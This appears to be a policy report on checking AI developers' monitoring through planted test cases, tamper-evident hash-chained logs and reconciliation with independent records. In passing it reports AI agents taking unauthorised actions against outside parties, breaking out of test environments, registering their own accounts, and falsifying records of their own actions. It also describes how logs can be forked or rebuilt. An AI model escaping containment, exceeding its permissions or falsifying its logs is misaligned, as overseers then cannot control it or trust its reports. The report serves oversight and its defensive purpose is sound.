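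The tester can also follow each case through the whole process. Suppose a tester plants 60 cases. The classifiers flag 51, reviewers judge 42 of those to be real, and 30 of the 42 reach the specialist team within the developer's own time limit. Of the 30 cases that don't, the classifiers missed nine, reviewers dismissed nine, and twelve were delayed, so a perfect classifier would recover at most nine.

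### Where to plant them

| Place | What the tester does | What the test measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | Opens ordinary-looking accounts and acts out attempts at misuse | The whole process, from logging to escalation | The requests must be convincing without being dangerous |
| Internal test runs | Instructs a model to misbehave, for example by sabotaging an experiment | Monitoring of the company's own agents | A model following instructions may misbehave differently from one acting on its own |
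| Alert queue | Slips prepared transcripts in among the real alerts | Reviewers' decisions | The test bypasses the classifiers |

Even obvious planted cases can reveal a coverage gap. While Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors, a tester posing as a contractor could have asked five blatantly forbidden questions and seen that none raised an alert. The standard tool for this kind of check in antivirus software is the EICAR test file, which is harmless but which scanners treat as a virus. A developer could send a similar agreed test message through every platform each day.

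*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers report what share of a model's subversive actions their oversight detects in internal runs, overall and by type of task. The model would have explicit instructions to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results. The paper rates the proposal's feasibility as low to moderate because the developer would need a sealed copy of its working environment and a record of every attempt. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers include similar results in their risk reports. It also recommends tests with "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to sabotage or deceive, and notes that Anthropic already uses them to check its monitoring.

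The alert queue is probably the easiest place to start planting test cases. A tester could insert a severe alert at three in the morning and see whether OpenAI's staff apply the company's new 30-minute rule for pausing activity. The tester should also plant harmless cases, because otherwise a reviewer who escalates everything would get a perfect score.

### How many cases a tester needs

If the monitoring catches 19 of 20 planted cases, the observed detection rate is 95 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. The developer could truthfully report the observed rate even if its monitoring misses a quarter of all such cases.

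A regulator may instead want proof that the rate is above some minimum, *r*. As with a clean random sample, the tester needs *n* cases without a miss, where *n* is large enough that r^n is below 0.05. For a minimum of 99 percent, that takes 299 cases.

| Detection rate to be shown | Cases needed if the monitoring misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
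| At least 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

Requiring a perfect score would be harsh, because monitoring that catches 99.5 percent of cases on average would catch all 299 planted cases only about 22 percent of the time. The regulator should therefore decide in advance how many misses to allow and set the number of planted cases accordingly.

The arithmetic also assumes the cases are independent. Twenty rewordings of one script are closer to one case than to twenty, because a classifier that misses one version will probably miss the others.

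### Undercover at the airport

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security has sent undercover testers through airport security for two decades. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports eight such audits since 2004. The department classifies the detailed results, but some have leaked. In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, the tester set off an alarm, but the screener who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back, so a better detector would not have helped.

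Fortune (2017) reported a later leak that put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. This may not mean that screeners had improved, since the later tests may have been easier. The official summary, DHS OIG (2017), gives no rate and says only that the tests found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also tests itself. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, analysed about 12,000 of these tests from the 2017 financial year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. Local airport staff ran some tests, and visiting teams from headquarters ran others using the same scenarios. The two groups got similar detection rates for checked baggage. At passenger checkpoints, local staff consistently recorded higher rates than the headquarters teams, and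 the gap exceeded the TSA's own limit for reliable results.

GAO staff who watched the tests found likely reasons. At one airport, the local official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew about a test because officials hid the items in the same bag every time. The TSA had nevertheless been reporting the local teams' rates to the White House budget office as a measure of its own performance.

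An AI developer that runs its own planted tests could easily make the same mistake, even in good faith. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) reports that the inspector general's office found its results consistent with the TSA's internal testing, so an agency can get accurate results from testing itself. But a regulator that sees only the developer's figure cannot tell whether it is accurate. The regulator could have outsiders repeat some of the developer's tests and compare the two rates, as the TSA did.

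The choice of scenarios also matters. Only one of the TSA's 30 scenarios in 2017 tested the fast lane for pre-approved passengers, although its own risk assessment listed 20 possible attacks through that lane. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested only its public chatbot.

An organization may also fail to fix the weaknesses that tests find. One of the TSA's testing offices submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them. By September 2018, three years after the process began, the TSA had formally resolved none of them.

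### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports also test their screeners continuously. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and shows the screener immediately afterwards whether the item was a test. This closely resembles planting cases in an alert queue.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these test images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who did well on the images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the images were a valid way to compare screeners.

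The images were a less reliable measure of how many real threats the screeners would catch. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the inserted images, and their score on the images rose over the four years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, which came from libraries of about 1,000. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also cite earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

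In the study's statistical model, the odds of catching the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of the odds of catching the simplest. At that ratio, a screener who caught 90 percent of the simplest tests would catch only about 52 percent of the most complex. A developer's detection rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how hard the tests were.

Planting cases can also improve the monitoring. People are more likely to overlook things they rarely see, and the inserted images give screeners more practice at finding them. But if a regulator planted cases for a month and then stopped, reviewers might become less alert, and the measured rate would then overstate how well they did for the rest of the year.

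The airport's software aimed to insert an item into 2.9 percent of bags. At a similar rate, a developer whose reviewers handle 10,000 alerts a year would plant about 300, roughly enough to demonstrate a 99 percent detection rate for the team as a whole. Comparing individual reviewers would take many more, since roughly 100 to 190 images per screener were needed in each half-year of the study to reach the minimum accepted reliability.

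### Authorised attacks on banks

Financial regulators already arrange covert tests inside private companies that hold sensitive data. Since 2014, specialists hired under Britain's CBEST programme have imitated real attackers in tests on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that the firm pays for accredited testers, the regulator oversees the exercise, and only a small control group inside the firm knows about it. The testers also assess how well the firm detected and responded to the attack.

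The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which summarises 13 assessments, reports kinds of failure that a regulator would look for at an AI developer, including poorly tuned monitoring and alerting, and network monitoring that let attackers make outside connections from unmonitored devices. The testers recorded 469 successful tactics, but the summary gives neither the number of attempts nor how many the firms noticed, so a detection rate can't be calculated.

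The EU has a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, and large banks there must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires at least 12 weeks of active testing. It also requires secrecy because security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual.

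The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) deals with several practical problems that an AI regulator would also face. The bank consents to the test in a contract that forbids the testers from destroying equipment, bribing or threatening employees, or attacking systems outside the agreed scope. The control team includes people with access to the top of the bank's escalation chain, who can stop a false alarm before someone calls the police. An official from the public authority can invalidate the test if anyone compromises its secrecy. The test has no pass or fail result, which gives the bank less reason to cheat but leaves the regulator without a simple standard to enforce.

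### What outsiders have tested at AI companies

Most outside tests of AI safeguards in 2025 and 2026 measured how well the safeguards block misuse. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on preventing biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal safety monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers.

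UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles two years of test results. According to the UK government, safeguards were improving, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured that variation in July 2026 by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and the organisation found no general method of defeating either for less than an estimated $14,000.

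A regulator can use these results to compare safeguards, but they don't show whether the company would have noticed the attack. A model might refuse 99 requests and answer the hundredth, while the monitoring flags the account after the tenth. It might also refuse all 100 without anyone learning that a customer was trying to make a weapon. To measure monitoring, the tester has to record what happened to the account and the alerts, along with the model's answers.

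METR staff came closer when they red-teamed agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, but METR's public summaries give no detection rate. A regulator could turn each weakness METR found into a set of planted cases and run the set again after the company says it has fixed the problem.

### Making the cases realistic and safe

A planted case is useful only if the monitoring treats it like a real one. Testers base cases on misuse they can imagine, and a real attacker may do something else. Past incidents are good source material, but a developer will have tuned its monitoring to catch those, so outsiders should write new cases as well.

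Reviewers may recognise a test from details such as a new account, a familiar writing style or a payment card that appeared in an earlier test. An AI monitor may also recognise tests, just as models recognise capability tests. Testers can vary these details, retire old cases and ask reviewers afterwards which alerts they thought were staged. If reviewers identify the staged alerts much better than chance, the measured rate is probably too high.

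AI testers need harmless stand-ins for real threats, just as airport testers use simulated explosives. Inside the company, these could be fake passwords or a worthless file labelled as model weights. Biological misuse is harder to imitate. A classifier trained on real toxins may ignore a safe question about an invented one. A realistic question would test the classifier better, but the model might answer it. The developer could have the system withhold answers from planted accounts, provided that the monitoring staff and their software cannot see which accounts are planted.

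Tests with live agents can harm outsiders. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but a planted test of a developer's monitoring should not rely on that monitoring to contain the agent.

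### Permission and the law

An outsider who plants dangerous requests without permission will probably break the developer's terms of use, and may lose the account or be reported to the police. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, if auditors follow established best practices. A contract like those in TIBER-EU could cover tests that the developer agrees to, but a regulator needs its own power to test a developer that refuses.

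No current AI law expressly provides for covert planted tests of a developer's monitoring. California's and New York's laws rely on disclosure, and Illinois will give its auditors access to materials but no right to run covert tests. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model and could presumably send it test requests, but it has no clear power to test the company's reviewers without warning them. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes closer. Its licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's risk monitoring is adequate, and planted cases would be an obvious way to do so.

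A short law based on the EU's rules for banks could require a covert test every year, let the regulator approve the cases, and limit knowledge of the test to a small, named control team at the company. Banks are normally tested every three years, which is too long a gap for developers that replace their models several times a year. The law should also specify what happens when staff are ready to report a planted case to the state. The simplest answer is for a member of the control team to intercept the finished report and count the case as a success.

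### Which failures planted cases can detect

Planted cases are the most direct way to measure missed detections. They can also find coverage gaps, but only on the platforms where someone plants them, so the tester needs a full list of the platforms that run the company's models. Cases planted in the alert queue measure how often reviewers dismiss real problems, although they can't show which of last year's alerts the reviewers got wrong.

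Withheld incidents are much harder to test for. The senior people who would decide to hide an incident often have to know about the test so they can stop a false alarm. A planted case can show whether staff pass a report up to them, but not what they would do with a real one.

To detect altered records, the tester can keep a copy of each planted case and later compare it with the version in the developer's files. This would expose a system that routinely loses or rewrites records. It would not catch a manager who deletes the record of one real incident, because the tester has no copy of that record.

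## Tamper-evident logs

A regulator could catch that manager by keeping a short fingerprint of the whole collection instead of a copy of every record, provided the company handed over the fingerprint before anyone had a reason to change anything. If someone later deleted or rewrote a single transcript, the fingerprint would no longer match. Engineers call this kind of log tamper-evident because anyone who holds the fingerprint can detect alterations, although the log does not prevent them.

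### From one hash to a tree of hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces hashes of 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers know of no practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

The simplest log would list one hash for each transcript, but anyone able to edit a transcript could probably edit its hash too. A hash chain ties the entries together, because each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

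hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A change to entry 500 alters its hash, which alters the hash of entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who holds only the latest hash can therefore detect a change to any earlier entry.

The drawback is that checking one old entry means working through everything after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains.

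This toy example can be worked by hand. Suppose a log has four entries, each the risk score a classifier gave a session: 12, 85, 40 and 7. Two simple rules replace SHA-256. The hash of an entry is the last two digits of seven times its score. The hash of a pair is the last two digits of the sum of three times the left hash and seven times the right hash.

| Step | Original log | After someone changes 85 to 15 |
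|---|---|---|
| Entries | 12, 85, 40, 7 | 12, 15, 40, 7 |
| Hashes of the entries | 84, 95, 80, 49 | 84, 05, 80, 49 |
| Hash of the left pair | 17 | 87 |
| Hash of the right pair | 83 | 83 |
| Root | 32 | 42 |

Lowering the second score makes a serious alert look harmless, but it also changes the root from 32 to 42. The toy rules are easy to cheat because they allow only 100 roots. Changing the last score from 7 to 37 as well would bring the root back to 32. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change.

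### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose an auditor holds only the root, 32, and the company wants to prove that the score of 85 was the second entry. The company sends the score, the hash of the first entry (84) and the hash of the right pair (83). The auditor computes 95 from the score, then 17 from 84 and 95, then 32 from 17 and 83. The result matches the root, which shows that the entry was in the log without revealing the other three scores to the auditor.

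*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) calls the extra hashes an audit path, and others call the full proof an inclusion proof. The proof stays short because doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins. A tree with that many entries has 29 levels of pairs, since 2^29 is about 537 million, so a proof for any one transcript would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes each.

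An auditor also needs to know that the company has only added to the log since the last visit. Suppose two more sessions score 60 and 22. Their hashes are 20 and 54, and the hash of the pair is 38. The new root combines the old root, 32, with the hash of this pair: 3 × 32 + 7 × 38 is 362, which gives 62. The company sends the auditor 38, and the auditor repeats this calculation and gets the new root, so the first four entries must still be there, unchanged and in the same order. With a real hash function, a company that had edited the second entry could not find any value connecting the old root to the new one.

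This is a consistency proof. It needs a few more hashes when the old log does not fill a complete branch of the tree, but its length grows as slowly as an inclusion proof's.

### Lodging the root with outsiders

A company that keeps the only copy of the root can defeat these protections by rebuilding the log. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that chains hashes over the steps of an AI-assisted decision. Verification caught all 2,000 alterations in Nakrani's tests. But Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could change an entry and recompute the whole chain. At the speeds Nakrani measured, this would take about four seconds for 100,000 entries.

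The company therefore has to send the root to someone outside it. If a regulator receives the root every day, the company can still rewrite last month's log, but the rewritten log will not match the roots the regulator already has. A root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the transcripts, so the objections to giving the state a live feed mostly do not apply. An agency with one employee could collect roots from every frontier developer automatically.

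The company can still change whatever it has written since the last root, so a daily root leaves a gap of up to a day. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) estimate the cost of shortening the gap with a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. For an agent that produces one event a second, posting a root every 100 seconds would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. They think a blockchain is worth using when the parties cannot agree on anyone to hold the roots. A developer and its regulator could presumably agree to keep the roots on a server at the agency, which would be simpler.

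METR had to leave open whether agents in the attack on Hugging Face changed old messages after taking over the system that stored their message board. Hourly roots could have settled this, because investigators could have used a root from before the takeover to check every message already in the log when that root was made.

None of the AI laws covered so far requires tamper-evident logs. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for the first group of uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the act does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

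### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest company could keep two logs, a complete one for its auditor and a cleaner one for the regulator. Each would pass every check on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked logs in this way at ten different points. They could not detect any of the forks from the log alone, but they detected all ten by comparing the forked logs with root hashes stored externally.

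An auditor and a regulator can discover that a developer has shown them different logs by comparing root hashes, without exchanging any records. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves the equivalent result for hash chains. Anyone who could build two different chains ending in the same hash could also break the hash function, so if the final hashes match, the logs do too.

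People forget to compare roots, however, and a company might know which of its overseers never talk to each other. Witnesses make the comparison routine. They are several independent organisations that receive each new root, check a consistency proof against the last root they signed, and sign the new one only if the proof holds. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to work by Syta and colleagues in 2016.

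Suppose there are five witnesses, and regulators accept a root only if four of them have signed it. To pass off two conflicting logs, the company would need four signatures on each, so at least three witnesses would have to break their own rule and sign both. If three signatures were enough, the two groups of signers might share only one member, and a single corrupt witness could make the fraud possible. The witnesses could include regulators in different countries, a university and even a rival developer, which would learn nothing from the root and would have little reason to help cover anything up.

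### From secure logs to website certificates

These ideas are decades old. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) starts the history with Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who chained hashes to time-stamp documents. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey then worked on logs stored on a machine that an attacker might take over. In designs of this kind, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old one. An intruder who seizes the machine at noon gets the current key but cannot recover the earlier keys needed to forge the morning's entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach later used trees to keep the proofs short.

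Forward integrity protects a company from an intruder, but it gives a regulator much less protection from the company, which could have kept a copy of the first key.

Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, deals with untrustworthy insiders across the whole internet. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real website rather than an impostor. Certification authorities issue the certificates, and a careless or compromised authority can issue one to the wrong person. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed logging certificates publicly so that anyone could audit the authorities. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, also describes auditing the logs themselves.

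The scheme exposes altered entries and also discourages certificate authorities from skipping the log. Its designers intended browsers to refuse any certificate that did not appear in a log, which would make an unlogged certificate useless. According to a later IETF draft standard, browser makers' policies often require two or more signed timestamps, each confirming that a log has accepted the certificate.

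An AI developer has no such incentive to log its models, since a model runs just as well when nobody logs it. A regulator could try to create one by requiring the developer's computing clusters to refuse any job that lacks a signed receipt from the log server. An engineer who forgot to connect a new test environment would find out within minutes, because nothing would run. The developer would still control the clusters, so an auditor would have to check that nobody could start a job without a receipt.

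Certificates are also public, unlike transcripts. A website's owner can search the log for certificates in its name and has a strong reason to do so. Nobody outside an AI company can browse its transcripts, so someone must be assigned to check them.

### What recent AI systems measure and leave out

Several prototypes from 2026 apply these methods to AI. Agent Flight Recorder and NovaFabric record an agent's run, including its tool calls, and seal the result. AuditWeave traces a conclusion back to its sources. Kao's system hashes each of a fixed number of fields, such as the inputs, outputs and model configuration, and signs the set, so every record is the same size and its length can't reveal what kind of event it describes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed receipt each time a safety rule allows or blocks a request.

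| System | What its developers found | Limits they admit |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | 22 microseconds per event; caught every alteration | Assumes honest recording; whoever controls the storage can rebuild the chain |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; caught every alteration once roots were lodged outside | Misses actions that bypass the recorder; entries written after an intruder takes over may be false |
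| Constant-size records (Kao) | A proof that forging a record means breaking the hash function or the signature | Assumes that something outside the system stores the final hash safely |
| Decision receipts (Beshane) | About 27,200 requests per second without waiting for the disk, and about 240 with | A signer can fork the log or omit requests before sealing; someone could restore an older copy |
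| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Rejected all three kinds of tampering; captured about 65 percent of the expected evidence | The holder of the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it |

The computing power needed to chain log entries is not a serious obstacle. At AuditWeave's speed, one processor core could chain 481 million entries in about three hours, though hashing very long transcripts would take longer.

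Nakrani says that the perfect detection rates follow from the way hash chains work, so the tests mainly confirm that the software has no bugs. Bindschaedler and colleagues report a more useful result. Their hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the log's final entry, because no later entry depended on it. A panicking employee would presumably most want to change that entry. Sealing each batch of entries in a Merkle tree made these changes detectable.

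NovaFabric's 65 percent is probably the most informative figure in the table, because the system's seal would still verify with a third of the evidence missing. The system recorded every model call that the test scenarios should have produced, and every call to tools connected through one common protocol, but it does not yet capture some other kinds of event.

If a system acts first and writes its log afterwards, a crash in between loses the record. Beshane measured the delay from waiting for each log entry to be saved to disk before acting, which the others mostly leave out. Waiting raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That would barely slow an agent that spends several seconds on each step, so a developer could wait when it logs its own agents. A chatbot with millions of users would need many log servers to do the same. Beshane's receipts record whether the disk write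 had finished, so an auditor can at least tell whether the company's system waited.

### Committing now and revealing later

A lodged root lets a developer keep its records private and still prove later what they contained. For its alert queue, this could work as follows:

1. When a reviewer closes an alert, the log server adds a long random number to the record and hashes the two together.
2. The server puts the hash in a Merkle tree and sends the day's root and the number of entries to the regulator.
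3. Months later, an auditor picks some entries at random.
4. The company hands over those records, their random numbers and an inclusion proof for each, which is 14 hashes long if the log holds 10,000 alerts.

Beshane warns that a hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess, which is why the random number matters. If a field can only be "low", "medium" or "high", an outsider can hash all three words and see which hash matches.

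Under this procedure, the company fixes the contents of every record before it knows which ones the auditor will choose, so it cannot alter the chosen ones undetected. The auditor can also ask for the full list of hashes, rebuild the tree and confirm the number of entries. For 481 million transcripts, the list would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Log records often contain both evidence and confidential information. A developer can hash each field separately, black out a customer's name, and supply the hash of the missing field so that the auditor can verify the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt whole events. A master key generates a key for each batch, which generates a key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot open the others. This restriction holds only while both sides cooperate, because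 if a court orders the developer to hand over a batch key, whoever receives it can open every event in that batch.

An auditor can use a root to identify exactly which transcript a company has deleted, but not to recover it. A law could treat a company's failure to produce a logged record as a violation in itself. The law would need exceptions, because customers may have a right to have their conversations erased. The company could log each erasure and the reason for it as a new entry, and the auditor could then investigate any unusual cluster of erasures in the week after an incident.

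### Where zero-knowledge proofs help

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A developer might use one to prove that exactly 41 alerts in yesterday's log are labeled "severe", without showing anyone the alerts. A regulator could compare that number with the developer's quarterly summary.

The computing power needed for a proof depends mostly on how much computation the claim involves. Counting labels in a log of 10,000 alerts takes tens of thousands of hashes, which should be manageable. Proving that the company's classifier gave a conversation the score in the log would take far more computation. A classifier with a billion parameters performs roughly a billion multiplications for every token it reads, and the proof has to cover all of them. This currently looks impractical for millions of conversations. An auditor could get similar assurance by rerunning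 the classifier on a few hundred conversations in the company's offices.

The recent logging systems give little reason for optimism about zero-knowledge proofs. Bindschaedler and colleagues list them as future work. An earlier version of Beshane's system had a zero-knowledge design, but the released prototype did not reproduce the paper's reported performance. Beshane has since removed the zero-knowledge part, calling it a "dummy" circuit.

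Tamper-evident logs cannot prove some of the most important claims, such as that a reviewer was right to close an alert. Nobody can write a formula for that judgment, so a person still has to read the transcript.

### Who should write the log

A hash chain preserves false records as well as accurate ones. METR found that some AI agents had falsified records of their own actions, and putting those records in a hash chain would only have made them look more trustworthy.

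In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects a record that is false when it is written. They added a hash chain to the record kept by an agent's harness (the software around the model), then made the harness record events falsely as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

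The researchers also ran a separate program outside the harness that logged every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. Comparing this log with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, they set the comparison rules before the runs, and the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI readers that relied on careful reading instead caught about half of the alterations at best, except for one that also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered records.

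The outside log has to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the message log, so the message log recorded the false result. The process log recorded the test's real exit code, which exposed the deception in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records because it rejected certain replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

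Developers must not let the monitored system write its own log. A separate server should write the log, under the control of a team that does not run the experiments, and the agents should have no permission to change it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. Dai and colleagues enforced this by routing each run's network connection only through the logging program, and no agent got around it.

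This protects the log from the agent, but not from the company. Dai and colleagues assumed that whoever runs the logging program is honest, and they checked the program's log against copies held by the company that supplied the model. At a frontier developer, the same company supplies the model, runs the agent and owns the logging server. It could set the server to write false entries from the start, and every root it lodged would match those entries.

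Figuera would have outside services record the requests they receive from agents. For each request, the service would sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a log with independent witnesses. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds. Figuera admits that no service has adopted the scheme, that a service could collude with whoever runs the agent, and that an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts. The scheme would also fail in some of the worst cases. The service identifies the owner from a token that the agent presents, and an agent that breaks out and registers its own account, as Claude Mythos 5 did, would have no reason to present one.

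Sealing a log cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no signature or hash chain can distinguish the two histories. Only an independent record, such as the mail server's, can reveal the third email.

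### Which failures a log can expose

Tamper-evident logs are the most reliable way to detect that someone altered or deleted a record after the company lodged the log's root hash, but they cannot detect that a record was false when it was written.

Tamper-evident logs also help when a company withholds an incident, because a log's root hash shows that the entries it covers existed by a certain date. Suppose the log for March 3 contains an engineer's note that a model may have escaped its test environment. The company can't later claim that it first heard of the problem on March 20, which could determine whether a 72-hour reporting deadline had passed. Someone still has to know which entry to ask for, so the log would be most useful alongside a tip from an employee.

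When a reviewer dismisses an alert, the log preserves the reviewer's name, the time and the stated reason, so no one can substitute a better reason after an accident without detection. An auditor still has to judge whether the reason was sound.

Tamper-evident logging cannot protect records that were never made. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's systems did not record flagged traffic on its contractor platforms, so a sealed log of the classifiers' flags there would have passed verification but contained no entries. When classifiers miss something, a log can at most guarantee that the transcripts are unaltered when someone searches them again with a better classifier.

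## Checking records against independent sources

A sealed log that omits an event still passes verification, so regulators need a second record, kept for another purpose, to find the gap. Accountants find such gaps by reconciling a company's books with its bank statements. An AI developer's billing system counts requests because customers pay for them, its scheduling software counts chip-hours because chips are scarce, and its network equipment counts traffic. Cloud providers, contractors and victims also have records that the developer can't edit.

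### Tracing three million missing requests

In a hypothetical example, a developer bills customers for 100 million requests in March, but its monitoring examined only 97 million of them. The auditor lists the identifiers of the other three million and groups them by date, model, data centre, account and settings. Random losses would be spread fairly evenly across these groups, whereas a configuration mistake tends to concentrate missing requests in a few of them.

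| What the auditor finds | Requests | How the auditor confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring ran late and filed the requests under April | 0.4 million | The same identifiers appear in April's log |
| The request failed after the customer was charged, and the model wrote nothing | 0.7 million | A random sample shows error codes and no output |
| The request went through a data centre that opened on March 9 | 1.5 million | Engineers admit that nobody connected it to the monitoring |
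| The request came from one of 40 accounts with an exemption | 0.3 million | The settings show the exemption, and someone has to justify each one |
| No explanation | 0.1 million | The auditor reads a sample, if the developer kept the text |

The new data centre is clearly a coverage gap, and the exempt accounts may be another. The remaining 100,000 requests matter even though they are a tenth of a percent of the total, because a customer planning an attack may need only a few dozen chats.

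Comparing totals alone would be a much weaker check, because duplicate records can hide missing ones. If the monitoring had also recorded two million requests twice, its total would be 99 million and the gap would appear to be one million. The auditor should therefore match individual requests, which requires only two lists of random identifiers. Nobody has to read a conversation until the auditor knows which ones are missing.

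### The count that would have exposed the contractor gap

Comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier results could have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors, provided that the classifier records a result for harmless text too. The contractors produced 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or about 400,000 a day, and there were no classifier results for them. Customer billing would not have revealed the problem, because the contractors were not customers. Counting stored transcripts would not have helped either, because Anthropic had kept the raw conversations.

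Even a count of alerts would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 later flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. That is roughly 110 a month. The original classifiers would have flagged a different number, but a month with no alerts from some 12 million exchanges should have made someone ask why.

A headcount could also have exposed the gap, because far more people were using the internal setting than Anthropic employs. For an outside check, an auditor could use the vendors' invoices, which presumably list hours or completed tasks and would at least have shown that the contractor platforms existed and were busy.

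Anthropic's safety policy now aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development and has AI search the logs for problems. thezvi, who quotes the policy, thinks Anthropic is not close to meeting all of its goals of this kind. An auditor could check whether the logs are complete by reconciling them with independent records, since a company cannot establish this from the logs alone.

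Test environments that are supposed to be sealed are particularly simple to check, because any outside traffic their network equipment records is a discrepancy. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 outside targets during its exercise, and Anthropic concedes that it and its partner Irregular could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. OpenAI's case was harder, because its agents got out through an internal server that had a legitimate reason to use the internet. An auditor would have had to compare the sites the server contacted with the list of sites it was supposed to contact.

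### Counts the developer does not keep

All of the internal counts come from the developer, and one mistake can affect several of them. Software that treats a platform as internal may leave it out of both monitoring and billing, so the two totals will match even though both omit that platform. Irregular's list of test runs would have been a better check on Anthropic's first search, which missed the January break-in. Large business customers also log what they send, so an auditor could ask a few dozen of them for their totals.

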